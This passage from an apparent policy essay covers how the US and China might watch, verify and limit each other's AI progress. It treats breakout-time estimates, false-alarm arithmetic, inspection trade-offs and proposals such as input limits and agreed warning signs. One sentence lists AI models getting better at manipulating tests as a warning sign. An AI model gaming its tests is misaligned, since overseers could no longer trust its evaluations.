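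AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals can't see each other's AI progress well enough for a strategy based on sabotage. Chips and data centers are the easiest to watch, but progress also depends on algorithms and data. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said its quality and low cost surprised them. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for intelligence services to follow, and the work is spread across many companies and sites.

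Spying to judge a rival's progress is also dangerous, because the same agent can steal the rival's methods, and the rival can't easily tell which the agent came for. AI Frontiers adds that governments may spread false information to make their programs look less advanced. Publishing a breakout time would give them more reason to do so, since a program that looks slow is safer from attack. But AI companies want investors to think they are fast, so a rival may have to decide whether to believe a government's reassuring figure or its companies' boasts.

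Delaney is more optimistic about what China could learn. He expects capable Chinese intelligence services, weak security at American companies, and an acceleration lasting months or years, which would give China time to notice. But he notes that influential people in China are more sceptical that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so China might see the evidence and misjudge its importance. Satellites also cannot show which algorithms a data center runs, though Delaney argues in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that a few well-placed spies would help a great deal.

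The evidence since then supports both. METR learned a lot about Anthropic's acceleration once METR staff were inside the company, but outsiders overestimated the compute behind Claude models until Anthropic disclosed it. A rival with good sources might make a useful estimate, but one relying on satellites could be badly wrong. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, investment in chips is fairly visible and investment in methods is mostly hidden, so states are still tempted to present their rivals with a fait accompli.

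Poor visibility produces false alarms as well as surprises. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and Washington mistakes this for a race to superintelligence. Suppose American analysts think a dash is 5% likely, and then see a large purchase of chips that would accompany 80% of dashes and 10% of ordinary expansions. The chance of a dash rises to about 30%, so the alarm is still more likely to be false than true. With a median breakout time of one year, the expected loss from waiting is now about 15, and attacking has the lower expected loss. With a median of two years, the expected loss from waiting is 4.4, which is just low enough to justify waiting and investigating.

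*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* makes a related objection to deterrence by sabotage, arguing that there is no obvious point at which to attack, so each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Cooperation on nonproliferation is a possible alternative. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds cumulative risks such as misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation to a game model of the race toward AGI, and finds that these risks could create conditions for such cooperation.

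### The cost of making the number believable

Rivals would find it hard to believe a breakout time published without supporting evidence. To check it, they would need to know about the program's chips, its best unreleased models and its training methods, which are the things a government most wants to protect.

Fearon describes the same difficulty before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders thought Japan was too weak to attack. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and a good plan for using it, but Russia would not have believed Japan if it had merely announced this, and revealing the plan would have made it less likely to work. Japan therefore kept its secret and went to war.

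Coe and Vaynman call this general problem the *transparency–security trade-off*. Inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the inspecting side gains by attacking. In their account, Saddam Hussein's Iraq suspended its weapons programs but then obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow the regime. Without those inspections, other governments could not be sure that the programs had ended, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

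The trade-off is mild when inspectors can check a few large sites that hold no other secrets, and severe when the activity being limited is small, quick and similar to civilian work. Data centers are large and few, but companies and armed forces may use the same buildings for unrelated secret work. AI research is small in scale, fast and almost identical to ordinary business. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone" for this reason. Instead of trying to limit AI in general, they would have leading states and companies agree to make military systems recognisably different from civilian ones. That would help inspectors find weapons, but would do less to show how close a commercial program was to superintelligence.

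Inspections can also shorten the inspecting country's own breakout time, for example if Chinese inspectors learned an American training method while estimating America's breakout time. A list of every data center's location would also help a rival choose targets to attack. Iran already bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

Some states accept intrusive inspections anyway. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that a leadership change or unrest in one country can make its rivals unsure what to expect, and that states which had assumed deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

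### Designs that could do less harm

Publishing a range would make small revisions less dramatic. If the estimate could be off by a factor of three in either direction, a median of 25 months gives a range of about 8 to 75 months, and a median of 23 months gives about 8 to 69. Few people would call that change a crisis. But with a range this wide, politicians could each quote whichever end suits their case, and a cautious rival will plan for eight months. Publishing a range is more honest than publishing a single number, but it would reassure rivals only if better evidence made the range narrower.

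The two governments could also agree on the assumptions behind the estimate, such as how fast methods improve and how many chips count as hidden, and revise them only on set dates. If breakout time then fell from 24 months to 18, both could see whether one government had added chips or scientists had changed their minds about algorithms. Only the added chips would be a possible breach. But a government with a secret, better method would know that the agreed assumption was wrong and would have a strong incentive to leave it in place.

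A safer approach is for the agreement to limit inputs, using breakout time only to decide what the limits should be. The Iran deal worked this way. It limited centrifuges and uranium, and a drop in estimated breakout time to 11 months would not in itself have violated it. An AI agreement could similarly limit chips, large training runs and the cables that connect chips. This removes most of the risk that a new forecast will cause a crisis. A state could still stockpile whatever the limits leave out, so the governments would have to recalculate breakout time regularly to look for gaps.

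In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), the former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes that the two governments agree on when to slow AI development instead of how fast it may advance. They would choose early warning signs, which could include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, models getting better at manipulating tests, and unusual increases in compute. If the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified development steps would slow or stop. The advantage over a breakout standard is that the agreed response to a warning sign is to slow the program, so the sign need not lead to an attack. However, the most important signs would appear inside companies, and a program that was secretly racing wouldn't report them.

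Any of these designs would be safer with a duty to consult before responding. Consultation lets an accused government explain a chip purchase or admit a mistake, and it is most useful when most alarms are false. But it takes time. In the earlier monitoring example, adding a month of talks to the four-month response raises the chance of being too late from 2% to 3% when breakout time is 12 months, but from 37% to 61% when it is six. A rival with only six months of warning may therefore see the talks as a trap, so the governments would need to agree on deadlines for answers while breakout time was still long. China and the United States could consult through the incident channel they agreed to open in September, if both were willing to use it for this purpose.
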